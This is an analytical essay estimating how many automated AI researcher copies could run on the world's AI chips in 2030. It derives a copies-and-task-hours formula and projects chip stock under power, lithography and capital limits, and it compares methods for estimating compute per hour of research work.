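# How many automated AI researchers the chips of 2030 could run

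## What is counted, and the formula for counting it

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the work of a skilled human AI researcher: read the literature, come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. How many could run is a separate question from whether any system qualifies today. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, and a company that has the file can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) explained that this limit matters because the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. They also noted that others had raised the possibility that, if most of the digital workers did AI research, they might speed up AI progress, which would then increase their number.

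Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands of workers to billions. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about future chips and models, but much of it arises because people count different things on different sets of chips. Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers on OpenAI's chips alone (with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million), while *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post on 01.me, estimates 6.8 million for the entire world.

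A single forecast can produce the same confusion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects one leading developer's hardware, predicts that by the end of 2027 the developer will use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a very capable AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. If we count copies, the answer is 1 million. If the thinking speed carries over fully into finished work, which is far from certain, those copies do 50 million hours of human work every hour, as much as 210 million people working 40-hour weeks. If the developer used all its compute this way, with the same output per unit of compute, the figure would be 3.5 billion people.

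### Copies, task-hours and full-time workers

A copy is one continuously running session of a model. Many copies share the same chips and stored weights, so a copy is not a separate machine. The number of copies measures how many pieces of work can be done at the same time, not how quickly each one gets done.

The natural unit of work is the task-hour, the amount of work a skilled human does in one hour, however long the AI takes to do it. A copy's serial speed is the number of task-hours it completes per hour of clock time. A copy at 1x works at human speed, and a copy at 3x does three hours of a person's debugging in one hour. Multiplying the number of copies by their serial speed gives the task-hours the whole workforce completes per hour.

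Task-hours per hour is hard to compare with a company's headcount because employees work only part of the week. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40 of them, so a copy that runs nonstop at 1x counts as 168/40 = 4.2 full-time-worker equivalents. This conversion adjusts only for working hours, not for any difference in quality between the copy's ideas and a person's.

Estimates often leave this conversion implicit. Epoch AI divided the tokens that OpenAI's models generate in a day by the tokens that match an eight-hour workday, so its "digital worker" works eight hours a day, seven days a week. Its 7 million workers therefore provide about 2.3 million task-hours per hour, or 9.8 million full-time-worker equivalents. The difference between 7 million and 9.8 million is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but reading the 7 million as copies that run nonstop at human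 speed would overstate the output threefold.

Copies and speed are worth counting separately even when their product is the same. A thousand copies at 10x and ten thousand copies at 1x both complete 10,000 task-hours per hour. But if each step of a 1,000 task-hour project depends on the one before, only one copy can work on it at a time. A 10x copy would finish in 100 hours, a little over four days, while a 1x copy would take about six weeks.

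### What a chip does when it runs a model

The numbers in a model's file are its weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Inference is running the finished model, which is what happens when an automated researcher works. A developer trains a given model more or less once, then runs inference on it for as long as it stays in use.

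Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, the chip runs the session's latest text through the model's weights. Many current models use only some of their weights, the active parameters, for any one token. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Each active parameter requires about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

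Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the industry's standard point of comparison, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so at its peak the chip could produce 5,000 tokens a second. Real workloads achieve only a fraction of that peak, called the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of around 5% to 30% for inference, which gives 250 to 1,500 tokens a second.

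Companies run many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare each chip's performance with an H100's, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100e is an amount of computing capacity, not necessarily one physical chip. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google-designed TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The conversion also depends on number format. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the same hardware may have different H100e counts at 8 bits and 16 bits.

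A more serious problem with the unit is that H100e normally measures arithmetic, but running a model also takes memory. AI chips come with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes as vertically stacked memory chips that balance capacity and bandwidth. Capacity limits how much data can stay close to the processor. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which exceeds the capacity of twelve H100s at 80 gigabytes each, so a larger group of chips has to hold the model together. Bandwidth limits how fast the processor can read the weights from memory, which it has to do again for each new token.

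Inference is affordable because many sessions can share each transfer of the weights to the processor. Once the weights arrive, the chip can apply them to the next token of a hundred sessions almost as easily as to one. Tom's Hardware, reporting on an inference benchmark, described a trade-off between tokens per second per chip and tokens per second per user. Serving many clients at once gets the most tokens out of each chip, but each client usually receives them more slowly.

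The KV cache largely limits how many sessions a developer can run at once on the same chips. Each token a model generates depends on all the earlier tokens in its session. To avoid repeating the computation for those earlier tokens every time, the chip stores the intermediate results, called keys and values (hence KV). Copies of the model share its weights, but each has its own KV cache, which grows as the session gets longer. An AI researcher that has spent a week working in one large codebase could take up far more memory than a chatbot answering a short question.

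Memory is one reason not to assume a fixed number of copies per H100e. Epoch AI's chip data show that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By those figures, the average H100e could handle nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of the year as at the start.

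### The formula, by two routes

The number of copies is a product of four terms:

copies = chip stock × developer's share × workforce share × copies served per chip

The chip stock is all existing AI chips, measured in H100e. One developer holds a share of these chips. It gives a fraction of its own chips, the workforce share, to automated researchers and uses the rest for training, experiments and paying customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI devoted around 44% of its compute to inference in 2025, but that figure covers all inference, so it is only a rough guide to the workforce share. Copies served per chip is an average per H100e, to match the units of the chip stock, and can be less than one if the model is big and its sessions are long.

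The output then follows:

task-hours per hour = copies × serial speed

Call this the copy route. It needs an estimate of how many sessions fit on a chip, which outsiders seldom have. Total token output is often easier to find or to work out, and it leads to the same place by a token route:

task-hours per hour = (total tokens per second ÷ tokens per task-hour) × 3,600

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Epoch AI used this approach, starting from a figure of about 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI.

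Here is an example of both routes with invented round numbers. Suppose the world has 1 million H100e, one developer holds 20% of them, and it gives 10% of its share to automated researchers. The researchers then get 20,000 H100e. If each H100e serves 5 copies, there are 100,000 copies. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second and a task-hour takes 90,000 tokens, a copy completes a task-hour in 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. Its serial speed is therefore 2x, and the workforce completes 200,000 task-hours per hour.

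In the token calculation, each H100e produces 5 × 50 = 250 tokens a second, so 20,000 of them produce 5 million. At 90,000 tokens per task-hour, that is 55.6 task-hours per second, or 200,000 per hour, the same result as before. Over a 168-hour week, this equals the work of 840,000 people working 40 hours each.

The two routes agree because their formulas are equivalent. A copy's serial speed is 3,600 times its tokens per second, divided by the tokens a task-hour takes. Multiplying this speed by the number of copies gives the token route's formula, since copies times tokens per second per copy equals total tokens per second. If the routes give different answers on real data, the inputs are inconsistent.

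Two mistakes are easy to make in this calculation. One is to mix kinds of token. Models read a great many tokens as well as writing them, so if the total includes tokens read but the figure for tokens per task-hour covers only those written, the result will overstate the workforce. The other is to ignore waiting. A copy that has launched an experiment may write nothing until the results come back, so the tokens per second used to calculate its serial speed must be an average over the whole clock hour, including idle time.

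The example also shows that the number of copies alone is a poor measure of how much work they do. If a task-hour took 270,000 tokens instead of 90,000, there would still be 100,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, but their serial speed would drop to two thirds of human speed and their total output to about 67,000 task-hours per hour.

### How many humans do this work now

The estimated number of automated researchers can be compared with the current staff of the frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these laboratories employed on the order of 10,000 people in total, and said the number of researchers was probably lower because not every employee is one.

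The laboratories have grown a lot since. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Those figures come from a Financial Times report, carried in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, that Reuters could not verify. Together, the two companies come to about 10,000 to 13,000 people. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, still had far more staff than either in September 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025). A total of around 20,000 for the frontier laboratories therefore now seems plausible, though none of these sources gives a total.

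These numbers are uncertain. Companies report headcounts only occasionally, and Epoch AI warns that a published figure may be months old. The counts also differ in whom they include. Many OpenAI employees work in support roles, but Epoch AI's count for Google's AI division might omit people in equivalent roles. Much of the recent hiring also has little to do with research. OpenAI's hiring plan, for example, covered sales and product development as well as research and engineering. 10,000 still looks like a reasonable round estimate of the number of people doing frontier AI research, though it is quite possibly too high.

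Ten thousand people on a 40-hour week work a total of 400,000 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so about 2,400 copies running nonstop at human speed would work the same number of hours.

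## How large the stock of AI chips could be in 2030

A projection of the chip stock starts from the chips that companies have already sold. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a database of AI chip sales, compiled from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, with a total of more than 15 million H100e (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). By May its estimate had risen to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The 20 million figure is the better starting point because much of the difference comes from the January data for Nvidia, which supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, ending on October 26, 2025.

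Not all of those chips were running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were working if data centres take three months to install a delivery, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the database also does not subtract retired chips. This will hardly matter by 2030, because even if every chip sold before 2026 had been retired by then, the loss would be only 20 million H100e.

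Sales of AI computing capacity have grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022, Epoch AI estimates, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The rate comes from a curve fitted to quarterly sales, not to the accumulated stock. The two rates converge if sales keep growing steadily, because recent sales then make up most of the stock. In 2025 they hadn't quite matched the long-run figure: the stock about tripled, and the capacity newly installed that year was 2.7 times the capacity installed in 2024. The latest quarterly news points the other way. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but that is one supplier in one quarter. (The memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown faster still, by 4.0x to 4.5x a year on Epoch AI's estimate.)

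### Extrapolating the trend to 2030

The simplest projection multiplies the stock by 3.3 for each of the five years from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030:

20 million × 3.3^5 = 20 million × 391 ≈ 7.8 billion H100e

That is nearly one H100 for every person alive. Compounding magnifies the uncertainty in the growth rate. The stock would be 2.9 billion H100s if it grew 2.7x a year and 23 billion if it grew 4.1x.

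A quick way to test a number like this is to estimate how much electricity the chips would need. The 15 million H100e in the January count would draw a little over 10 GW, or about 670 watts per H100e. At that ratio, 7.8 billion H100e would need about 5,200 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that the world, excluding AI, will use 26,300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 3,000 GW. The chips would therefore need over 70% more electricity than all other uses combined.

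Even this is too generous, because the 10 GW covers only the chips, and a data centre also needs power for servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for these, and estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Dividing 30 GW by 20 million H100e gives 1,500 watts of facility power per H100e.

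The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the average H100e would be 5.4 times as efficient after five years, and its share of facility power would fall from 1,500 watts to about 280. The 7.8 billion H100e would still need about 2,200 GW, equal to nearly three quarters of the world's other electricity use.

So growth has to slow, and we can estimate by how much by working back from power demand to the number of chips. *AI in 2030* projects that AI's total power demand will grow by about 1.6x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 2x. At 1.6x a year, demand would rise from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 315 GW at the end of 2030. At 280 watts per H100e, that is enough for 1.1 billion H100e, a seventh of the naive figure. The stock would therefore grow by 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24x a year.

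Other forecasters reached nearly the same growth rate from different starting points. *AI 2027* forecast growth of 2.25x a year through 2027, with chip efficiency growing 1.35x a year and production 1.65x. It projected 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. *AI in 2030* used 2.3x a year to project 600 million H100e by 2030, starting from 3.7 million in mid-2024. That implies about 13 million at the end of 2025, but actual sales had reached 20 million by then. Growth of 2.3x a year from 20 million gives 1.3 billion at the end of 2030.

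The 40% efficiency gain is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H100 draws 700 watts. Nvidia's B200, which went on sale about two years later, draws 1,200 watts and counts as 2.5 H100e, or 475 watts per H100e. That is an improvement of only about 20% a year. The later B300 draws more power than the B200 for the same number of H100e, at least when the chips are compared on 8-bit arithmetic.

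### Whether power is the limit

Analysts disagree about how much electricity will limit the stock of AI chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calls power the main technological barrier to building AI data centres in the United States. It estimated that AI data centres' power demand worldwide could grow by more than 130 GW by 2030, while American generating capacity was due to grow by only 30 GW, much of it unsuitable. *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, from Modern Power Systems, reports a projection that AI's power capacity in the United States will rise from around 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030.

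Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that scaling power in the United States won't be a problem. Epoch AI's researchers have also argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Developers can build their own gas generation off the grid or combine solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* pointed out that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead.

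The second view seems more persuasive if the stock needs a few hundred gigawatts worldwide. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an expensive chip, so developers can afford to pay well above the usual price for it. Forecasts of grid generation are therefore a poor guide to how much power they could get by 2030. Power can still delay a particular site by years, and developers could not get the 2,200 GW that the naive extrapolation needs, however well they planned.

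### Memory, packaging and fabrication

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs: a processor made on a silicon wafer using the most advanced processes, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory closely enough for them to exchange data quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors and essentially controls the leading packaging technology, CoWoS. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make HBM. Supplies of all three inputs have been tight since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

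Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for capacity at TSMC's existing factories. They already used nearly all the packaging and HBM, so the supply of those could grow only as fast as manufacturers added capacity. Epoch AI therefore concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottleneck that year.

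The main limit on AI chips has changed over time and will probably change again. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a summary of Patel's interview, lists the limits as packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, processor wafers and memory from 2026, and lithography machines from 2028 to 2030. Patel and Epoch AI differ about 2025, but they may disagree less than it appears, because Epoch AI asked what limited chip production, while Patel's list also includes what companies need to run the chips.

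Phone makers are already losing chipmaking capacity to AI, and Xiaomi is cutting production by half, according to a blog post, Kandek (2026). The post also reports that one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, takes about 55,000 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Memory thus uses nearly three times as many wafers as the processors, and about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending now goes on it.

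Patel expects the tightest constraint by 2030 to be extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. The wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin chips need about 2 million passes through these machines. That is a year's work for 3.5 machines, each making about 65 passes an hour, day and night.

The world has about 300 EUV machines. ASML ships around 70 a year and may ship a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 GW of new AI chips a year. On average, about 500 machines would be available over the five years. If they made only AI chips, they could produce roughly 140 GW a year, or 700 GW in total. This rules out the naive extrapolation even with the 40% efficiency gains, since 2,200 GW is about three times that total.

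In practice, phones, laptops and ordinary servers will still use some of that capacity. The ceiling is also approximate, because future chip designs may need more or fewer passes per gigawatt. But if AI power grows by 1.6x a year, reaching 315 GW by 2030, it would take about 40% of the machines' output over the five years. That would be a large shift of capacity from the rest of the electronics industry, but a possible one, since Nvidia alone has secured over 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, according to the same summary of the interview.

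### Capital

Funding may limit the stock of AI chips before manufacturing capacity does. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest data centre companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, use up savings or find outside investors.

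A rough price per H100e is enough to estimate the cost of any projected stock. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow about threefold again in 2026, from 20 million H100e to 60 million. If the 40 million new H100e cost $1 trillion, each one costs $25,000, including the building and equipment around it. That looks plausible, since the chips alone cost about $17,000 per H100e, based on a price of about $43,000 for a B300. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same H100e might cost around $8,800 in 2030.

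On the naive trend, the world would add 5.5 billion H100e in 2030 alone. At $8,800 each, they would cost $48 trillion, over 40% of today's world output. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the leading developers, whose computing capacity has recently grown about fourfold a year. Once they use most of the world's chips, sustaining that pace would require total spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

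Even if spending stayed flat at $1 trillion a year, the stock would reach about 380 million H100e by the end of 2030, because the same money would buy 30% more computing power each year.

### Low, central and high stocks

Spending seems likely to determine how large the stock becomes after 2027, so the three cases below differ only in spending. In all three, the stock triples in 2026 at a cost of $1 trillion, and a dollar buys 30% more capacity each year.

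| Case | Spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Stock at end of 2030 | Average growth per year | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Halves in 2027, then stays flat | $0.5 trillion | 220 million H100e | 1.6x | 125 GW |
| Central | Doubles gradually by 2030 | $2 trillion | 600 million H100e | 2.0x | 250 GW |
| High | Grows 50% a year | $5 trillion | 1.2 billion H100e | 2.25x | 415 GW |

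The power column assumes that chips sold in 2025 need 1,250 watts per H100e with overheads, that each later year's chips are 40% more efficient, and that old chips keep running. (This is why the low case needs more than 280 watts per H100e: older chips make up more of its stock.)

The low case assumes an investment slump, which could happen if AI revenue fell short of what the data centres' funders expected. The stock would still grow elevenfold. The central case assumes that spending grows much more slowly than its recent 70% a year, because the biggest buyers are running out of cash from their own businesses. It reaches the same 600 million as Epoch AI's 2025 projection, but starts higher and grows more slowly.

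In the high case, AI is profitable enough to attract $5 trillion in a single year, nearly 5% of today's world output. The new chips of 2030 would use about two thirds of the EUV capacity implied by Patel's figures. The 415 GW is close to the 435 GW that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecast in 2025 for AI in 2030. A stock well above 1.2 billion would probably require both that AI had already transformed the economy and that chipmaking expanded faster than ASML's current plans allow.

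These totals depend heavily on growth in the first year. Epoch AI's looser range for 2026 is twofold to threefold, and if the same spending only doubled the stock that year, the central case would end at about 300 million. If new chips improved by 20% a year instead of 40%, the central stock would still be 600 million but would need about 400 GW. The totals also count chips as soon as they are sold, so if installation took three months, about a tenth of the central stock would not yet be running at the end of 2030.

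### From the world's chips to one developer's

No laboratory has the whole stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends mostly on how long chips take to install. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives newer estimates for five developers. The last column divides each estimate by the 16 million H100e probably in operation at the time.

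| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of working stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

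Of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed how its data centres' power capacity has grown, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI laboratory.

How many AI chips a company owns is a poor guide to how much computing power it uses to develop AI. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But about half of Google's AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs recommendation systems and other products. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore counts the chips a developer rents or uses,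 whoever owns them, and the developer's share in the formula should be measured the same way.

The leading AI companies' shares of the world's compute are likely to rise. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI expects roughly the same gap in 2026, with Anthropic's compute perhaps growing even faster. OpenAI forecasts internally that its power capacity in 2027 will be in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, and chips become 40% more efficient each year, OpenAI would have about 22 million H100e at the end of 2027. In the central case, the world would have bought about 120 million by then, so OpenAI's share would be around 18%.

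What happens after 2027 is much less certain. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this naive, and it is inconsistent with the central case, in which the world's stock only doubles each year on average. Other companies also hold long-term contracts for much of the supply, and the two leaders would have to buy out those contracts.

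It seems reasonable to assume that one leading developer will have 20% of the stock in 2030, with 10% if the market stays as divided as it is now and 30% if it consolidates. In the central case, 20% is 120 million H100e. This is close to Epoch AI's 2024 projection, which allowed for the division of chips between laboratories and estimated that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100e for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The developer would still have to choose how much of its 120 million to use for automated researchers.

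Crediting one laboratory with all 600 million would overstate its workforce fivefold. Adding up developers' chips risks a smaller error, double counting, because developers rent chips from one another. xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, for its own models, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Those chips now belong in Anthropic's total instead of xAI's.

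## How much inference compute an hour of research work takes

The number of automated researchers that a developer with 120 million H100e could run depends on how much compute an hour of research takes. Nobody can measure that directly until a system does a researcher's whole job. Analysts have estimated it for other kinds of work, based on the computation in a human brain, the speed of human thought, the tokens that models use on tasks with known human times, or the cost of those tasks. When converted to FLOP per task-hour, the estimates differ by more than a thousandfold.

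### The brain and the speed of thought

The brain estimate is the simplest. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure Epoch AI uses, an hour of human work takes

10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

A worker at human speed would therefore occupy a whole H100 running flat out on 16-bit numbers, or ten of them at 10% utilisation.

This assumes that software needs as much arithmetic as a brain to produce the same work, and there is little reason to expect that. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than any person, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Brains also spend much of their effort on seeing, moving and keeping the body running, none of which helps with a research problem. The 10^15 figure is uncertain too, because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it is hard to estimate how many FLOP/s a brain does. The estimate also depends only on the brain, so it doesn't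 change as AI models improve.

The speed of human thought gives one estimate of how many tokens an hour of research takes. Epoch AI assumes people think at around 380 words a minute. That is 22,800 words an hour, or about 30,000 tokens, and 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies a faster human speed of 10 words a second, or 48,000 tokens an hour. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, 30,000 tokens an hour would take between 3 × 10^15 and 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP per task-hour.

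The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that one token from a model is worth one token of human thought. The true ratio depends on the task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking time would suggest, but more tokens on programming tasks.

### Tokens and dollars on timed tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gives models software tasks for which it knows how long skilled people take. On these tasks GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, according to Epoch AI. That is 3 to 30 times as many as the speed of thought would suggest. The arithmetic per task-hour then has these limits:

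10^5 tokens × 10^11 FLOP per token = 10^16 FLOP
10^6 tokens × 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

This is the most trustworthy of the four methods because it starts from work that a model has actually done. But that work has to resemble research, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that can be scored, both of which researchers often lack.

The FLOP per token may also have risen since GPT-5. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* speculates, based on the memory of the newest servers, that the largest models of 2026 have about 800 billion active parameters. Each token would then take 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP, and a task-hour would take 1.6 × 10^17 to 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP if the token counts stayed the same.

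The last estimate starts from price. At $10 per million output tokens, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens GPT-5 uses for an hour of work cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same hour. Converting those dollars to FLOP requires a price for chip time. An H100e costs about $25,000, including its share of the building and equipment, so if it runs continuously for five years, each hour costs 57 cents before electricity. At 10% of its 8-bit peak, it does 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP in that hour. On those assumptions, $1 to $10 would buy between 1.3 × 10^18 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

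That is 20 to 130 times as much as the token count implies, mostly because the price also covers idle chips, salaries, the cost of training the model, and profit. Spending therefore gives a loose upper limit on the compute, unless the company sells below cost. An advantage of using spending is that the bill includes every failed attempt and repeated step.

| Starting point | Needed per task-hour | FLOP per task-hour |
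|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 30,000 tokens | 3 × 10^15 to 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Timed tasks | 100,000 to 1 million tokens | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Human brain | 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Spending | $1 to $10 | at most 1.3 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^19 |

### How Epoch AI reached 7 million workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI combined the speed of thought with the timed tasks. The first step was to estimate how many tokens OpenAI could produce a day. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, and roughly 480,000 of them were running models rather than training them or testing ideas. Those could do around 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

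Usage figures gave a second estimate. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate they would have been sending about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI assumed that customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models add a quarter to that, making 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. This looks reasonable compared with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models processed in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

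At 240,000 tokens per working day, 19 trillion tokens would be enough for 80 million workers. At METR's rates, eight hours of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same supply would be enough for 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI did not know how much human thought a GPT-5 token is worth, so it combined the two estimates and got the median of 7 million and the very wide interval around it. The midpoint of METR's range of workers is about 7.6 million on a logarithmic scale, so the comparison with human thought seems to have barely changed the median. It probably mainly raised the top of the interval.

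The median implies that a task-hour takes about 340,000 tokens and 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP. These figures are OpenAI's daily tokens and FLOP divided by the 56 million task-hours that seven million people complete in an eight-hour day. Each of the 480,000 H100e would be completing nearly five task-hours every hour.

Epoch AI also worked out what the brain method would give:

10^25 FLOP per day ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 116,000 workers

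Epoch AI rounded the brain-based estimate to 100,000 workers and described it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70. Even that overstates the disagreement, because the brain-based calculation assumes 24 hours of work a day and Epoch AI's assumes eight. If both assumed eight hours, the brain method would give about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's number. The methods therefore differ by a factor of 20 in compute per task-hour, with 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP for the brain and 1.8 × 10^17 implied by Epoch AI's median.

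The 7 million figure applies only to tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so it doesn't measure the number of researchers, and it is out of date as a count of agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. They based their estimate on the supply of memory instead of on tokens.

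### New tokens and cached tokens

Token counts for agents can mislead by a factor of ten or more, because an agent has already read most of the tokens in its logs. On each turn, it reads the session so far, chooses an action such as running a test, and gets a result, which is added to the session for the next turn.

Suppose each turn of a session adds 2,000 tokens and the model takes the whole session so far as input. The input then grows from 2,000 tokens on the first turn to 200,000 on the hundredth. A log that counts all input will record the sum, 10.1 million tokens, although only 200,000 were new.

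The other 9.9 million tokens come from the KV cache, so the chip does not run them through the model's weights again. It still compares every new token with the cached ones, which takes compute that the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter leaves out. In a very long session, these comparisons become a noticeable part of the work. Even so, counting 2 FLOP per active parameter for each cached token would badly overstate the compute.

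Real logs look much like this example. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured agents on five software tasks and priced their tokens at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low thinking effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of tokens, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of cost, low effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
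| Share of cost, maximum effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

New input and output together made up about 10% of all tokens at low effort and under 6% at maximum effort. Multiplying the total by the full FLOP per token would therefore overstate the arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 18.

Other data show similar proportions. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts account for more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It also cites a call-centre consultancy whose coding agents used 96% of their input to reread old conversation. In sessions that Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays to test hardware, the context grows past 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI's index of inference hardware assumes 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones for each request, according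 to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

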